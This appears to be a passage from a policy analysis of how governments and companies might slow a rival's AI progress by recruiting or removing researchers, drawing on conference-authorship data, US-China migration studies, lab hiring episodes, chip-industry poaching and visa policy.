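AI researchers need an intelligence service's help less than Iranian nuclear scientists do, because many can move abroad by accepting a job and applying for a visa. Amiri's promised $5 million, paid over 20 years, would come to $250,000 a year, far less than the $100 million signing bonuses Altman described. A state that wants to attract AI researchers can usually do more by making immigration easy than by arranging secret escapes.

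Secret help to leave could still matter to researchers whose government forbids them to travel, or to those who want to leave a military or highly classified project but can't resign and join a foreign company. These researchers are the closest equivalents to Iran's nuclear scientists, and they may become more common if governments take control of frontier AI work.

A secret defection would also waste more of a researcher's skill than an ordinary job move. A defector with a new identity can't easily cite past publications or ask former colleagues for references. The Iranian engineer reached MIT only after the CIA intervened, and then spent years on a doctorate. An AI researcher who spent even one year in hiding would fall behind in a fast-moving field, so the rival would lose the researcher's work long before the receiving state gained much of it.

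A foreign government would value a defecting AI researcher mainly for information about the lab's methods, failed experiments and plans, some of which a new employer could not lawfully use. But plans for the next model soon go out of date, so a government that wanted to follow the lab's progress might prefer an informant who kept working there, and this would not slow the lab down.

Staged conferences could do more harm in AI than the Brain Drain did in nuclear physics, because AI researchers in rival countries still exchange ideas and find collaborators at international meetings. If governments suspected that some meetings were recruitment traps, they might stop their researchers from attending. That could slow the rival a little, but the state that staged the conferences would also learn less about the rival's work.

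The grant programs for Soviet weapons scientists would be hard to copy while AI companies compete for staff. Modest grants attracted scientists whose pay had collapsed, but they would not attract AI researchers with several well-paid offers. The approach could become useful if a large lab failed or a government closed a military AI project, leaving people with dangerous knowledge out of work.

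## Where top AI researchers work and how they move between China and the United States

How much a state can slow a rival by removing AI researchers depends on how many the rival has and how many the state can reach. About three-quarters of the leading researchers in the latest count work in China or the United States, and public records cover both countries fairly well.

### How studies define a top researcher

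There is no register of the world's best AI researchers, so most studies look at who writes papers for NeurIPS, a large, selective annual conference on machine learning. According to KrASIA, the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, about one in four.

The longest series of counts began at MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains that staff used LinkedIn and personal websites to record where each author took a first degree, did graduate study and currently worked. The first degree stands in for nationality. Anyone who took it at a Chinese university is counted as "Chinese-origin", even an American citizen, while someone who grew up in Shanghai but went to college in California is counted as American.

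MacroPolo recorded where researchers work separately from where their employers are headquartered. A person in Tencent's American office, for example, works in the United States for a Chinese company. This distinction matters for targeting because a government has legal power over people on its territory, even if their work benefits a company based elsewhere.

MacroPolo describes the authors it tracks as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers, and those whose papers were selected for oral presentation as the top 2 per cent. But it bases these percentages on paper acceptance rates, which don't measure how good individual researchers are. The sample includes some students with one good paper and misses some excellent researchers who submit nothing.

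### The shift from 2019 to 2025

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared the 2019 and 2022 conferences, using random samples of 675 and 867 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026). They used AI tools to trace the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives further figures for the earlier years.

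| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at the conference | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin authors working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The Carnegie Endowment counts more papers for 2025 than KrASIA does, probably because it includes the conference's smaller tracks. The two Carnegie studies also give different figures for the American share in 2022, 42 and 46 per cent. That gap is within the sampling error of about seven percentage points, but the changes between 2022 and 2025 are larger.

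The share of authors working in the United States fell between 2022 and 2025, but their number did not, because the conference more than doubled in size. If papers had about as many authors in both years, the number of authors rose by roughly 60 per cent in the United States and more than tripled in China.

The Economist reached almost the same result as Carnegie by counting only first authors, who usually do most of the work on a paper. For 2025 it counted 2,152 first authors in China, 1,810 in the United States and fewer than 250 in any other country, according to figures reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). Of 5,290 papers, that gives China 41 per cent and the United States 34 per cent. The Carnegie shares are 40.6 and 34.2 per cent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Because the two counts agree, China's lead is unlikely to be an accident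 of sampling, although both depend on the same conference.

China's lead is much larger in less selective counts. The research-data company Digital Science finds 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Its earlier total for China was 30,000, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*. The increase may partly reflect a change in who counts as active.

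In the most selective count, MacroPolo found that the United States was by far the most common workplace in 2022 for researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation. China may therefore have many more people who can do AI research than the United States but fewer of the very best, although these data are four years old.

### Chinese researchers in the United States mostly stay

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the 87 per cent figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Even at the low end of that range, four-fifths had stayed through six years that included a pandemic and severe political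 tension.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Many had left universities for companies since 2019. But the study defines American institutions by their headquarters, so it would count someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing as having stayed.

Earlier foreign graduates also tended to stay in the United States. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 77 per cent of more than 178,000 foreigners who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in February 2017. The long-term rate for Chinese graduates has been around 90 per cent, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. The AI researchers therefore stayed at about the usual rate, even though China had far more to offer them than it had offered earlier graduates.

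The ten who went to China had more influence than their number suggests. Two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the new companies now releases some of the world's best open models. A founder also brings in investors and gives other researchers a reason to move. Even if only a small share of researchers return, they can help the other country's program considerably.

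Returns to China may also have increased since the study ended. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers moving back. The number returning can rise even if the rate is low, because many more Chinese researchers are now abroad.

### Who works at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 reasoning model alarmed American investors in January 2025, publishes the names of its contributors. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of people named on its first five major papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

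An update by the Hoover Institution (2026) added two more papers and found much the same pattern. The number of contributors grew from 223 to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them were now in China.

Some of the American affiliations look doubtful. The original study's list of institutions includes a children's hospital, a fuel-cell maker and a charity for infants. The database behind the study probably confused some DeepSeek staff with other scientists of the same name. If so, the number with American experience is too high and the share who never left China is too low.

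The Hoover Institution found that the 80 contributors with American affiliations averaged 4,108 citations each, more than the other contributors did. The same errors could exaggerate how accomplished the American-trained staff are, because a record that mistakenly merges two scientists tends to have more citations and more affiliations. American training may well have made these researchers more productive, but the comparison can't show by how much.

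The lists also include many people who did no research. Of the 197 people on the paper for DeepSeek's V3 model, 30 labelled data, 17 worked on business and legal compliance, two had mixed roles, and the other 148 worked only in research and engineering. The company named 18 of the 194 people on the R1 paper as "core contributors". This suggests that a small group led the project, but a label on one paper is weak evidence of how soon others could do the same work.

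Thirty-one people contributed to all five of the original DeepSeek papers, and the Hoover Institution reports that 31 contributed to all seven. Unless the two studies matched names differently, these should be the same people, since anyone who contributed to all seven also contributed to the first five. DeepSeek seems to have kept this group together from January 2024 until about April 2026, although a paper can credit people who have already left. Meanwhile, it added at least 133 other contributors in a year.

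### How both findings can be true

The DeepSeek studies found that most researchers with American experience had returned to China, while Sheehan and Zhuang found that most had stayed in the United States. Much of this difference comes from whom they sampled. Zegart and Johnston sampled people who had worked for DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so they were bound to find many who had returned. Because their sample leaves out almost everyone who went to the United States and built a career there, it can show how much DeepSeek gained from American training but not how often Chinese researchers leave the United States.

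The conference data covers yet another group of researchers. Most authors in 2025 were not authors in 2019, because the conference had grown fourfold. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China can therefore rise without anyone leaving the United States. It rises, for example, when a student takes a first degree in Beijing, stays for a doctorate and joins a Chinese company.

The number of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors working outside China rose between 2022 and 2025, but their share fell. MacroPolo's 2022 sample implies that the conference had at most about 12,500 authors, of whom about 2,500 were Chinese-origin researchers working outside China. By 2025, that group had grown to about 4,500. Over the same period, the number of Chinese-origin authors working in China rose from about 3,300 to 10,000. Part of this growth came from existing researchers who began submitting papers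 to NeurIPS, so it overstates the number of new researchers.

The Carnegie Endowment's net migration figures can mislead readers about recent moves. In its 2025 sample, the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China had a net loss of 1,729. These totals closely match the difference between the number of researchers working in each country and the number who earned their first degree there, so they count moves over whole careers, including some from decades ago. A country can therefore keep a large net gain for years after new arrivals have slowed.

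The flow of AI experts into the United States seems to have slowed, and a Stanford report quoted by Fortune (2026) describes it as "dramatically slowing". The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Chinese graduates can now more easily find good AI jobs at home, while tighter visa rules make it harder to study in America. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma said that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had helped build a "formidable" industry. If jobs at home are the main cause, easier visas would bring only some of these graduates to the United States.

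### What conference papers miss

Several leading American labs now publish little of their best work. A professor who joins one of them and stops writing papers drops out of the conference data without leaving the United States. This could account for part of the fall in the American share, since many of the people Sheehan and Zhuang followed had moved from universities to companies. Their study avoided the problem by looking up each person's job. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have published more openly, which may make China's position look stronger than it is.

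Universities also dominate the conference. According to KrASIA, Tsinghua University had the most authors of any institution in 2025, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Carnegie Endowment puts Peking University first, so the order depends on the method. Most of these authors have probably never worked on a frontier training run.

Conference authorship is a weak sign of who matters to an AI program. An engineer who can find out why a training run on 100,000 chips keeps failing may never submit a paper, while someone with three papers on a specialised topic in learning theory may contribute nothing to a lab's next model. Authorship shows who can do original research, so it is a better guide to the supply of possible recruits than to the importance of a lab's current staff.

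The few figures on closed labs vary widely. About 15 per cent of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to an analysis by The Economist that 凤凰网 cites. The same article cites a leaked list in which half of the first staff at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. Conference data can't show the share at either company, because the estimate that Chinese-origin researchers make up at most about half of authors in the United States is an average over hundreds of employers.

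### How much of each pool a rival can reach

If the Carnegie shares hold for all 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference, about 10,400 of them work in China and 8,800 in the United States. The remaining quarter, about 6,400 people, work in other countries, where either side could try to recruit them. Europe may be the easiest place to recruit, because only 60 per cent of the researchers who took their first degrees there have stayed, compared with 77 per cent in South Korea.

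Losing a few researchers chosen at random would have little effect on pools of this size. If 100 average researchers left China's pool of 10,400, the country would lose about 1 per cent of its research labour. The earlier formula, with equal weights for people and chips and a year to replace the losses, gives a delay of less than a day. These datasets don't show which researchers' loss would matter more.

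Chinese labs have many people to consider as replacements for lost researchers. China had about 30 NeurIPS authors for every person named on DeepSeek's seven papers. The supply of younger people is larger still. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. These numbers suggest that labs could fill ordinary research jobs quickly, but they are much weaker evidence about senior jobs.

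The United States can physically reach few of the people who work on AI in China. More than 95 per cent of authors working in China also took their first degrees there, and over half of DeepSeek's staff have no recorded affiliation abroad. Researchers who have never lived in America are less likely to have former colleagues there who could recommend them for a job. American employers can still make them offers, but American officials have no legal power over them unless they travel or need something from the United States.

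China can reach more AI researchers in the United States than the United States can reach in China. Around 4,500 Chinese-origin authors work outside China, most of them probably in the United States, and many have relatives in China or want to visit. The Carnegie Endowment found 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each American-origin researcher in China, which implies that at most about 150 authors with American first degrees work in China. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to one.

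A researcher's first degree is only a rough guide to how much power China has over them. Some researchers with Chinese first degrees have become American citizens and have no close family left in China. Others hold Chinese passports but took their first degree in the United States, so the studies count them as American even though China can put more pressure on them than on the first group. Chinese employers can try to attract either group with job offers.

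The American government has full legal power over Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, but most of them work for American universities and companies, so removing them would mostly slow the American program.

The American program also depends more on people from abroad than China's does. About two-thirds of the authors working in the United States earned their first degree in another country, compared with fewer than one in 20 of those working in China. A rival could therefore weaken the American program over time by giving graduates better reasons to stay at home, without approaching anyone already working in the United States.

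That effect would be slow. About 2 per cent of the 2019 group left for other countries each year, so even with no new arrivals from China, most of the Chinese-origin researchers now in the United States would probably still be there in 2030. A contest lasting two or three years will depend mostly on people who already have the relevant experience. Over 10 or 15 years, today's students would become senior researchers, and China's lead in training and keeping them would matter much more.

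Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined every accepted paper at the 2025 conference and found that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco were increasingly the main centres of AI research. This concentration could make both countries more vulnerable, because fear or a travel restriction in one city could affect many labs at once. But it also makes replacements easier to find, since a researcher who leaves one lab in San Francisco can join another without moving house.

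## Hiring away a rival's AI researchers

Researchers' moves between AI companies show what happens when a frontier lab loses people. The effects are hard to judge because companies announce new models but not delays. Outsiders can only look at the models each company released afterwards and consider whether the lab that lost researchers slowed down, whether the one that hired them sped up, and what else changed in the meantime.

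### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to poor reviews. Two months later it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The company then offered researchers at rival labs pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark*). Verdict reported that eight researchers had left OpenAI for Meta by mid-2025.

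Meta needed about 16 months from the start of its hiring to reach the frontier. The new unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and ranked in the top five on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests, according to The Decoder. An update in July still trailed the leaders on a coding test, according to Fortune (2026). 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* that in September another update ranked third on the index, behind two Anthropic models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged October's Muse Wonder to be behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard tests, and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

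Better researchers probably explain part of this. Meta said its team had rebuilt its training methods from scratch in nine months, and that Muse Spark matched Llama 4's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Some of that gain would have come anyway, because methods improved across the field during the year.

Meta was also buying huge numbers of chips. It trained Muse Wonder in a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reports that the company plans to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years. Llama 4 was also an unusually weak starting point, and with its resources Meta would probably have done better next time with the staff it already had.

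OpenAI's chief research officer told staff the loss felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. But OpenAI kept releasing models quickly, with GPT-5.4 out by April 2026, GPT-5.6 by July and GPT-6 Astra by October.

A delay of a few weeks would not show up in a list of release dates, because companies move launches by that much for commercial reasons. Roytburg (2025), in *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'*, reports that industry insiders estimate fewer than 1,000 people in the world can push the frontier forward on their own. Suppose OpenAI employed 100 to 200 of them and they did all its research. Eight average members would then supply 4 to 8 per cent of its research labour. If people and chips have equal weight and replacing the eight takes a year, the earlier formula gives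 a delay of four to seven days. If the eight were three times as productive as their colleagues, the delay would be about one and a half to three weeks. OpenAI's record makes a delay of many months unlikely but doesn't rule out one of a few weeks.

The eight may also not have been the people OpenAI most needed. In December 2025 the same research chief said that Meta had tried to hire half of his direct reports and that all of them had refused. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his staff could easily have contradicted a false claim.

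Meta could not count on keeping everyone it hired. Albergotti (2026) reported in September that one of its best-paid researchers was leaving and had stayed only until the company launched its Muse assistant and models. Fried reported that another researcher had left OpenAI for a start-up, returned to OpenAI, and moved to Meta in August, all within about two years. When researchers change jobs this often, a lab has a fair chance of rehiring someone it lost, and the new employer may keep that person long enough to work on only one or two models.

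### The departures that founded Anthropic

In late December 2020, OpenAI announced that its vice-president of research was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a new project (OpenAI, 2020). He had jointly set the company's research direction and helped build GPT-3, which OpenAI had released that May. The group founded Anthropic in January 2021. Contrary Research says 14 other researchers eventually followed him there from OpenAI.

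This loss was much heavier than the one in 2025. OpenAI was still a small company, and the people who left included several who had made GPT-3 work. If losing a team could cripple a frontier lab, this loss should have crippled OpenAI.

OpenAI did take longer to produce its next major model. GPT-3 came out about 15 months after GPT-2, but GPT-4 took almost three years more, until March 2023. The departures may have contributed, but GPT-4 also needed far more compute, on machines that Microsoft first had to build, and OpenAI spent months testing the model after it finished training in August 2022. During those months OpenAI released ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was the best model available when it came out. Even if the departures slowed the company, it stayed ahead for at least two years after the split.

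Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022, about 18 months after its founding. Experienced people could therefore build a competitive lab from scratch that quickly, though a frontier model cost far less then than it does now.

The main effect on OpenAI came later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that by May 2026 Anthropic's rise had left OpenAI "playing catch-up". Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold at OpenAI, rates that would put Anthropic ahead in mid-2026. Anthropic's rise also depended on the many billions of dollars it had raised by then and the thousands of other people it had hired, but the founders had created the company that attracted those investors and recruits.

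Departures from OpenAI continued, and by August 2024 only three of its 11 original founders remained, according to Fortune (2024). The next month OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model. The release shows that a lab can lose most of its original leaders over several years and still make one of the field's largest advances. It shows little about how much the latest founders to leave mattered, because most of the work on o1 must have happened before they left.

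A government would see these departures differently than a company would. OpenAI gained a formidable competitor, but both labs are in San Francisco, so the United States lost nothing and may have gained from having two strong labs. If the same group had started its company in another country, that country would have had a frontier lab within two years.

### Alibaba's Qwen team after its leader left

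Qwen is a family of AI models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and developers have downloaded its open versions about three billion times. The Qwen team's leader resigned on 4 March 2026. According to 凤凰网, Qwen then had no permanent head for six months. The chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business stood in at first, and the company later merged the team into a new division that reported to the group's chief executive. In September Alibaba gave the job to a researcher who had joined in 2021 and had been running most of the team's training work since March.

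By then Alibaba's best model, Qwen 3.8 Max, ranked seventh on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first on Artificial Analysis's index of agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps. Qwen4 was already in training. The team had lost its leader and spent half a year under temporary management, but it was still producing models close to the best in the world.

The Qwen team may have done better under its old leader, but seventh place is hard to interpret without knowing how the team would otherwise have ranked. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* also describes several rounds of restructuring during the year, which could have slowed the work even if nobody had resigned. Disputes about how to run a team can also cause resignations, in which case blaming the whole slowdown on the leader's departure partly reverses cause and effect.

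TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) reported that in November Alibaba denied a rumour that another senior member of the Qwen team had left, and said it would sue the publisher. A company has reason to fear such rumours even when they are false, because recruiters call more often when they think a team is breaking up.

At least some of the expertise Qwen lost stayed in China. In August a former Qwen engineer started a company in Shanghai, according to *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (宋, 2026).

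### What a $100 million offer shows

An offer of $100 million reflects what the hirer expects to gain, which can be far more than the former employer loses.

Meta's spending plans average about $200 billion a year. A researcher who made one year of that spending 0.05 per cent more productive would be worth $100 million to the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted an economist who thought such a sum could be reasonable for a star at Meta, which had made $62.4 billion in profit the year before. A smaller lab could be right not to match Meta's offer for the same researcher, because it would have fewer chips for that person to put to better use.

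Differences in pay also exaggerate differences in ability. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers at frontier labs earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn around a million dollars. It attributes the gap to what economists call the superstar effect. When one person's work reaches a huge market, and several slightly weaker people can't do the same job by working together, employers will pay far more for a small advantage in quality. Similarly, an Olympic sprint champion may beat the runner-up by a tenth of a second and earn many times as much.

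Epoch AI illustrates this with a lab that can run only ten large experiments at once. A star gets useful results from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Adding more very good researchers hardly helps, because they tend to find the same two. If the star leaves, the lab gets a third fewer results until it finds another star. That is a serious loss, but far smaller than one would expect from a tenfold difference in pay.

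Part of what a lab pays to hire a rival's researchers may be for information. Researchers remember the results of expensive experiments that other labs have not run, and the hiring lab can save a lot of money by not repeating them. The former employer still has those results and continues its work at the same speed, but its lead shrinks because the hiring lab catches up.

A company's own decisions are better evidence of how much losing a researcher hurts it. A lab that lets a researcher leave instead of matching an offer has probably judged that keeping them is worth less than the price. That price is only a rough upper limit on the researcher's value to the lab, because matching one offer can force it to raise everybody's pay, and some people leave for reasons that money won't fix. But OpenAI could raise billions from investors and still let eight people leave, so it evidently thought it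 could manage without them.

### Thousand Talents and recent moves to China

Nearly all these moves took place within one country. The largest effort to hire across borders is Thousand Talents, which the Chinese government started in 2008 to recruit leading scientists and engineers from abroad, most of them Chinese. *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise* (2019), a U.S. Senate investigation, reported that the program had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. Many kept their foreign jobs and worked in China for part of the year, so although they may have taken knowledge to China, the program did little to slow American research.

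The best measurements come from a branch for younger scientists, which required a full-time move. *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) compared its recruits with similar scientists who stayed abroad. The recruits were very good but, as a group, below the top tier. After they moved, they published more than their peers abroad. Most of the increase came in papers on which they were the last author, who in many fields is the head of the laboratory. Shi, Liu and Wang attribute the increase to larger teams and more funding.

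China therefore gained productive laboratory heads by giving promising people resources they could not have had elsewhere so early in their careers. The study did not measure how much the countries they left had lost. The loss was probably small in most cases, because an American university can usually fill a junior post from a long list of applicants. A senior researcher at a frontier lab is harder to replace, but the program had the most trouble attracting senior people.

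Government money matters less in AI. Reuters reported in 2023 that Qiming, the program that largely replaced Thousand Talents, offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). That could persuade a postdoctoral researcher to move, but a frontier lab pays its ordinary researchers more than that every year.

Chinese companies can come much closer to American pay, and they have hired more senior people. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, hired a senior researcher from Google DeepMind in early 2025 to lead basic AI research, and Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist that December. Both companies could give a new leader plenty of staff and money, though American export controls restricted their access to the best chips. Google and OpenAI each lost one person and showed no sign of slowing, so if these moves narrowed the gap, they did so by helping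 the Chinese companies.

### Chip engineers who left TSMC

Chipmaking has a longer record of cross-border recruitment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has been losing engineers to South Korea and China for more than 20 years. Like a frontier lab, it depends on expensive equipment and on skills learned mainly on the job.

The best-known case is a former TSMC research director who joined Samsung in 2011. Around the start of 2015, Samsung began mass production of chips with a new three-dimensional transistor, some months before TSMC had a comparable process ready. Samsung won part of Apple's processor orders for that year. TSMC blamed the move and sued its former employee. But Samsung had been developing such transistors with partners for years and was spending heavily, so it might have been first even without the hire.

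TSMC responded by paying about 400 engineers more to work in shifts, so that research on a later generation of chips continued day and night. By 2016 it was again Apple's only supplier of new iPhone processors, and it has led the industry since about 2018. Even if the former director deserves all the credit for Samsung's success, TSMC lost first place for only one generation.

The same engineer moved to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2017. SMIC had been stuck at 28-nanometre chips, but it began producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022. He probably sped this up, but SMIC also had large state subsidies and thousands of research staff. Progress has since become harder because export restrictions prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Skilled people brought SMIC to the point where equipment limited its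 progress, and Chinese AI companies could reach a similar point if they recruited excellent researchers but could not buy enough chips.

TSMC kept advancing even as large numbers of engineers left Taiwan. In 2019 the Taiwanese magazine *Business Weekly* estimated that about 3,000 semiconductor engineers had moved to China, nearly a tenth of the island's engineers in semiconductor research and development. The following year TSMC began mass-producing 5-nanometre chips, ahead of every competitor. The engineers left over many years and from many companies, so TSMC had time to train others.

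Recruitment did not always help the hirer either. Nikkei Asia reported in 2020 that two new Chinese chip companies, HSMC and QXIC, had together hired more than 100 engineers and managers from TSMC. HSMC ran out of money and closed without selling any chips, and QXIC also failed. A state that only wanted to weaken TSMC would not have cared much about these failures, because the engineers had left, but TSMC wasn't noticeably weaker without them.

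Taiwan treats recruitment by Chinese companies as a security threat and bars them from operating or recruiting there without permission. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, and had searched 34 places and questioned 90 people. It accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese office that looked like an ordinary foreign investment. The bureau had opened more than 100 such cases since the end of 2020.

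These figures measure Taiwan's effort, not how many engineers it has kept. The investigations probably make recruitment harder, since a company that has to hide its ownership can't easily advertise jobs or use its reputation to attract people. But an engineer determined to leave can still fly to Shanghai and apply in person. China's orders against recruiting from DeepSeek serve the same purpose as Taiwan's rules.

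### What a government could add

A government could afford to outbid most companies for a while. Paying 100 of the 200 researchers at a rival's lab $10 million a year each to leave would cost $1 billion a year. If those 100 supplied half of the lab's research labour, then in the earlier model losing them would delay the lab by about seven weeks, provided it could replace them within a year. The lead would shift by more if the researchers also did useful work for their new employer.

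The calculation assumes that the researchers would accept, but enough would probably refuse to make the plan fail. Half of the research chief's direct reports at OpenAI turned Meta down, although Meta was offering enormous sums for similar work in the same part of California. Moving to a rival country would be much harder, since researchers may have to uproot their families and couldn't easily go back. The lab would also notice long before the hundredth departure and raise pay, so the government might spend most of its money making the rival's researchers richer.

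Governments can offer researchers some things that companies can't, such as residence permits, the right for their spouses to work, and permission to bring their parents. They can also reserve public computing power for newcomers, which matters to people who choose jobs partly by how many chips they will have. Meta's chief executive told an interviewer in 2025 that having "the most compute per researcher" helped to attract the best people. A government could also finance a whole team that wanted to leave its employer and start a company. Anthropic's founders showed how quickly such a team can become a serious competitor.

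However, a researcher who joins a talent program openly sponsored by a foreign government may attract the attention of investigators, whereas taking a job at a foreign company is an ordinary career move. Chinese officials stopped using the name Thousand Talents in public in 2018 because American scrutiny had made the name a liability for the people on the program's lists. A government that wants to attract researchers may do better to make its companies and universities good places to work and leave the recruiting to them.

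### How labs keep their researchers

Pay is a lab's quickest defence against poaching. After Meta's offers in 2025, OpenAI said it was "recalibrating comp" and looking for new ways to reward its best people. Labs commonly pay in shares that employees receive over several years, so anyone who leaves early gives up part of the award. Trade-secret suits and non-compete terms can also make leaving harder, where the law allows them.

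Money does not always decide whether researchers leave. OpenAI's research chief said people stayed because they believed in the company's direction and its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first. He added that even colleagues with offers from Meta did not expect Meta to reach it first. If researchers want to work for the likely winner, a leading lab will keep its people more easily than one that has begun to fall behind. Early departures from a struggling lab could then lead to more, which makes it the easiest target, but rivals also have the least reason to worry about it.

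A lab can protect its lead by restricting each project's results to the people who need them, so that someone who leaves takes only part of the lab's knowledge to a competitor. The lab still loses that person's work. Secrecy also slows research even when no one leaves, because teams that can't see each other's results repeat failed experiments and miss useful ideas.

Splitting knowledge between teams can make departures more damaging. If only three people know how one part of the training process works, a rival has to hire one of them to learn it, but losing all three could stop the lab's next run. Training more people in each critical job reduces that risk but also increases the number of people a rival could hire for that knowledge.

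## Visa refusals, travel warnings and exit bans

A government can interfere when a researcher who has accepted a job abroad tries to leave one country or enter another. The United States has mostly tried to keep some Chinese researchers from entering, to prevent them from learning things useful to China's armed forces. China has mostly tried to stop its own researchers from leaving because they could take what they know to the United States.

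### American limits on entry

In May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars some Chinese citizens from coming to the United States for graduate study or research. It applies to people who have studied at, worked for or taken money from an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months and refused nearly 2,000 applications under the order in fiscal year 2021. CSET estimated in 2021 that the order could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 per cent of the Chinese citizens starting American graduate degrees in science and technology. The order has no end date, and the Biden administration kept it.

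The order is an imprecise way of finding people who could help a rival's AI program. It is based largely on where someone has studied or worked, and the government has never published its list of organisations. Officials can refuse a student from a university with defence ties and admit an equally able student from another, who learns the same things and is just as free to work on military AI later.

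In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. About 270,000 Chinese students were in the country. Two weeks later, after trade talks with China, Trump said its students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. By then the State Department had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, but these were for students of all nationalities, most of whom had overstayed or broken a law. Rubio's threat probably still discouraged some Chinese students from coming, because a doctorate takes five years or more and the government had changed its position twice within a few weeks.

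American employers use the H-1B visa to hire skilled foreigners. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers outside the country, and a federal judge upheld it that December. The order was to expire on 21 September 2026 unless the president extended it. A frontier lab that pays ordinary researchers around a million dollars a year can easily afford the fee, but a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher usually can't. Officials exempted foreigners already in the country on another visa, such as new graduates, so the fee mainly affects universities and small companies hiring directly from abroad.

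Chinese researchers have also faced less formal discouragement. In a 2021 survey cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Several engineers told Carnegie that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices, or those of friends and colleagues.

The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Visa policy can't explain the whole drop, because the count starts three years before Proclamation 10043.

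### Where the excluded people went

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to trace where students went as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral program, and those who did attend became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the country afterwards. In both cases they became more likely to move to another English-speaking country.

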